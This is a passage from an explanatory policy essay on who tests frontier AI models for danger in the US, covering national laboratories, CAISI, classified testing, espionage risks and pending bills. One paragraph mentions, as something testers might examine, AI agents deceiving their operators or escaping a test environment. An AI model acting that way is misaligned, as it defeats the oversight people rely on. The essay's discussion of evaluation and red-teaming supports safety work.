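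### How much of this tests for danger?

All four parts of the team's method measure how well a model does science, and the paper's safety tests are small by comparison. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues ran a chemical-risk test, CHEMRISK, on GPT-4o and o1. They also ran DecodingTrust, a group of eight tests, on Llama 2, which was already an old model by 2025. DecodingTrust covers topics including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness, so a model could pass all eight tests and still give competent advice on making a nerve agent.

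Madireddy's 2025 lecture gave safety more attention. It introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a test of hazardous knowledge that SciTrust 2.0 also uses. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 developing its 3,668 questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The lecture also described a technique from the same outside project that alters a model's internal activity until its score on those questions falls to chance, while leaving its general knowledge almost intact. This is closer to Stevens's second problem because it changes the model. But further training might still restore the hazardous knowledge in a model that scores at chance.

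The evaluation team's web page describes larger plans, including red-teaming, filters on model inputs and outputs, statistical guarantees, and better tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. The page is undated and reports no results for these plans. AuroraGPT also has a separate group for fine-tuning and alignment, but the project's published results are mostly about evaluation.

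The team at Argonne, a national laboratory, has already done part of what Stevens proposed by comparing models built by several companies. Some of them, including o1, were among the most capable available when the work began. But the team mostly compared how useful the models were to scientists, and all the models named in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Cappello advised repeating the work as models improve, so a C for Llama 3 or an E for GPT-4o is now little guide to what a frontier model can do for scientists or for people who would misuse it.

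## Why give the testing to national laboratories, and what do they test now?

Stevens offered four reasons for involving the laboratories: they have supercomputers, employ scientists in many fields, can run powerful models in secure facilities, and belong to DOE, which he called a "trusted neutral party". He made most of these points while arguing that DOE should build AI, so some of them fit testing only loosely. For example, he was talking about developing advanced AI systems when he told the committee that DOE was the only agency with "all the resources under one roof".

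Stevens's best argument is probably the range of scientists at the laboratories. A test of dangerous knowledge needs people who can write the questions and recognise a correct answer, and few organisations employ weapons physicists, chemists and microbiologists together. Turk put the laboratories' workforce at more than 70,000 and pointed out at the hearing that the laboratories already work for other agencies as well as DOE.

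The laboratories' expertise suits some hazards better than others, though. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quoted a Democratic committee aide who thought that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might take national security expertise. The aide thought an outside group might know more about whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

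### Classified knowledge

Turk, not Stevens, argued that AI companies cannot see all the relevant threats because the intelligence agencies and the national security establishment hold much of the information. He added that companies invest in what their customers want, while the government can help limit the harm to everyone else. DOE has its own intelligence branch, and Turk said the department was already using its knowledge of nuclear weapons to study how AI might help a country develop them faster.

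Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot can help design a nuclear weapon. Its staff can ask questions based on textbooks and check the answers against public sources. But if the chatbot makes an odd suggestion, it takes a weapons scientist to tell whether it is nonsense or happens to match a secret method.

The questions, the marking criteria and some of the model's answers may be classified, so scientists can't send them to a company's ordinary servers. Either the company gives the government a copy of its model to run on a secure computer, or the scientists water down the questions until they are safe to send. Although neither man spelled out the connection, Turk's argument supports Stevens's request for "secure enclaves" in which staff could develop, use and evaluate powerful models, because without such a facility the government couldn't make full use of what it knows.

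The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biological weapons because much of the relevant biology is in published papers, and the students in the exercise that alarmed Manchin had no access to secrets.

### Building models and judging them

Stevens expected the laboratories to be "a primary developer of AI models" for science and national security. DOE also works with leading American companies on computing and AI, so it would be judging its own partners and, to some extent, competitors. It might go easy on a partner or be hard on a rival, and people would suspect bias even if its judgments were honest.

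One argument for using the national laboratories is that they don't depend on AI developers for income. Mingyan Liu made a similar case in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes that federally funded research centres assess the government's tests of frontier models. Agreements with their government sponsors restrict these centres' outside work, so they have no financial stake in the result. Liu named Defense Department centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but Argonne and most other DOE laboratories have the same legal status. However, a laboratory with its own large model to promote would have a non-financial stake in the result.

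Stevens's division of labour between laboratories and regulators is a better safeguard, because the people who build DOE's models wouldn't decide whether anyone else's models pass. Liu criticised a June 2026 executive order on testing models' hacking abilities for lacking this kind of separation. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

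DOE's neutrality also doesn't extend to foreign developers. Stevens wanted the United States to lead the world in AI and his proposed programme to help establish international norms and "deterrents" against hostile uses. A Chinese developer has little reason to see the department that maintains America's nuclear weapons as neutral. This matters more for models that stay on a foreign company's servers than for open models, which a laboratory can download without permission.

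### Computing power and espionage

Turk told the senators that DOE ran four of the world's ten fastest "openly benchmarked" supercomputers. The qualification matters because owners of large computers choose whether to enter them in public rankings, and many AI companies don't. Companies have also installed large AI computers faster than the laboratories have. Computing power alone is therefore a weak reason to choose a laboratory.

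It isn't a reason to reject one either. Testing usually takes far less computing than training, as the earlier worked example suggests, so a laboratory doesn't have to match a company's whole data centre to test the company's model. DOE can offer large computers under government control, some of which already handle classified work.

Espionage is a more serious objection. In Rev's transcript, Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, said that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese researchers at the leading US nuclear weapons laboratory since 1987, and that they later helped China advance military technologies. Later in the hearing he made the stronger claim that 162 Chinese nationals had stolen sensitive material from Los Alamos. He also said more than 4,000 Chinese nationals were working at the national laboratories as of 2021.

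Barrasso asked Stevens how the laboratories vetted foreign staff. Stevens described background checks, screening for people who had joined foreign recruitment programmes, and a long form that even visitors had to complete. He thought the laboratories did "a quite good job". He also warned that more than 60% of computer science graduate students in the country were foreign-born, and that the workforce needed to build advanced AI would not function without them. Turk said that AI was one of six technologies to which DOE gave extra protection, but conceded that "we always need to do more".

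Puglisi, a former senior counterintelligence officer, told the committee that American defences had developed to fight the Soviets and looked for intelligence officers and direct military uses. China, she said, was now after know-how at an earlier stage of research. She called this a national problem, not one specific to DOE.

A testing programme would give spies two new targets: the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a stolen copy) and the answer key. The key is sensitive because good marking criteria for weapons questions are themselves a guide to making weapons. For nuclear tests, the key adds fairly little risk, since the weapons laboratories already hold the underlying secrets. The weights are harder to protect because each additional copy needs guarding. A laboratory could reduce that risk by testing most models on the company's own servers and asking for a copy only when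 the questions are classified.

### What the government did next

Stevens told Cantwell that NIST staff had joined the laboratories' working groups to connect DOE's resources to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Turk agreed and said they needed to do "even more" together. Neither named the groups, and it is unclear what the groups produced.

On 30 October 2023, less than two months after the hearing, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop a plan for evaluation tools and testbeds. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's output could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop guardrails to reduce those risks.

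This was close to what Stevens and Turk had described, but neither of them necessarily inspired it. Turk was speaking for the administration that wrote the order, so his testimony may have reflected plans already under way.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That removed DOE's instructions to build the tools but didn't forbid the department to test models. The fate of the tools DOE had begun is hard to trace. Commerce's AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up at NIST, continued testing models after the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

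The NNSA's work on nuclear risk also began before the order. Turk wrote in September 2023 that the agency was working with industry to analyse the output of AI models and develop safeguards against malicious use. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed a classifier, an AI filter designed to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that it was already using the filter on Claude. The classifier is more a safeguard than a test, but it shows how weapons specialists can contribute to a company's product without handing over everything they know.

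### A regulator in Energy or in Commerce?

Senator Josh Hawley spent his time at the 2023 hearing pressing Turk about radioactive contamination near St Louis. Two years later he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would create an evaluation programme inside DOE within 90 days of becoming law.

The bill goes much further than Stevens did. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and, on request, give DOE their code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the ban depends only on taking part, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after receiving an alarming report.

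DOE would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations, which could ease the worry about favouritism. DOE would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. If it took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months of testing to base its recommendation on. DOE would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", which might make it hard for companies to see the department as neutral.

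MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that the government can't be confident it knows what capabilities companies are creating unless they have a duty to disclose what happens during training and internal use. A test before release comes too late if the danger arises inside the company. The analysis supports the act, and MIRI is a research group that wants governments to prevent the unsafe development of superintelligence. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

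By the end of 2026, the main competing proposals would place the regulator in the Commerce Department rather than DOE. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, a power Stevens never sought for DOE.

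A Commerce regulator might still need the laboratories. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Much of the government's expertise on nuclear weapons is in DOE.

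Cantwell, who had asked Stevens how to get NIST and DOE working together, released her own principles in October 2026. Under them, NIST would set the standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Her plan has no legislative text yet, so it doesn't specify which agencies would do the government's testing.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short proposal with no named author or sponsor, gives the laboratories a more definite role. NIST, the laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check the safeguards.

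This proposal is the closest to Stevens's idea that the laboratories should supply methods for others to apply. It uses DOE's nuclear hazard categories as one of its templates, which may be optimistic because DOE sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and nobody has an equivalent quantity to measure in an AI model. The agencies would have to rely on the kinds of tests described earlier, despite their errors.

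### Who tests frontier models now

The Department of Energy (DOE) presents the Genesis Mission, its current AI programme, as a way to speed up discovery, and Zhang described its aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. Scientists on the programme will need to check the models they use, but DOE has not prominently described any plan to test outside developers' models for danger.

CAISI does most of the government's known testing. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that it had also renegotiated the two earlier ones. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national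 security testing* (2026), developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets CAISI test what a model knows as well as what it refuses to answer.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as ExecutiveGov reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). That is far fewer than the 1,100 models Stevens mentioned to the Senate. CAISI has concentrated on the leading developers, which makes sense if the most capable models pose most of the danger, but does little to solve the problem of scale he raised. It has also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so it doesn't only test models from companies that have signed agreements.

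The government has accepted the case for classified testing, but it gave the tests of hacking ability to agencies other than DOE. The June 2026 order that Liu criticised directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* lists Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce as the departments involved, but not Energy. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

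Private companies also write some of the tests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with a government centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses a newer abbreviation for the centre. DOE is therefore not the only source of tests even in chemistry, one of its laboratories' own subjects.

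The laboratories' clearest link to frontier testing is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI leads. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members included DOE and ten DOE laboratories. NIST reported that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The taskforce gives CAISI access to specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons whom it would struggle to hire. The NNSA contributes nuclear knowledge, and Argonne's AuroraGPT team compares commercial models on scientific work. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of CAISI's evaluations the laboratories' scientists helped to design, or whether any ran on DOE's supercomputers.
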